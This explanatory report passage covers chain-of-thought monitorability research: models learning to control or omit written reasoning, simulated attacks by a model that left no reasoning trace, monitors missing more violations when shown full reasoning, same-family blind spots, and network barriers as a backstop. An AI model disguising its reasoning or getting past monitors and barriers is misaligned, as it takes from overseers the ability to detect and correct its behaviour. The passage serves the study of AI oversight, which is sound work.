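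OpenAI expects the same trend. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. As this improves, a monitor may have less to read. The second is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when told to, because a model with more control could in principle leave out something important. OpenAI found that better basic training and some changes to models' design improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures are imperfect. Developers would still find the trend hard to avoid, because it comes partly from the methods that make models more capable.

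Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports large differences between recent models in OpenAI's tests of whether they could follow instructions to change their reasoning. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. These models were following instructions, so the figures don't show how often they would disguise their reasoning on their own. But some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

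Falling monitorability also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's checks raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but the checks would also raise fewer flags if they caught a smaller share of its bad behaviour.

A monitor can miss more violations when it has more to read. In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19 per cent of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, so discarding the reasoning would be a mistake. The result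 adds to the case for running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without.

AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A monitor from another developer might catch more, but outside evaluators can't always use one. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI thinks this made its evaluations less effective.

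A strong barrier makes a test much less dependent on its monitor. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to act outside a test. A monitor that misses 19 per cent of them lets through 190, and one that misses 51 per cent lets through 510. If a network barrier independently stops 99 per cent of attempts, those totals fall to about two and five. The worse monitor still more than doubles the number of successful attempts, but adding the barrier makes a far larger difference. The barrier also works just as well when a model writes down less of its reasoning. However, it may weaken as models get better at finding software flaws, so evaluators need to retest it with each new model.
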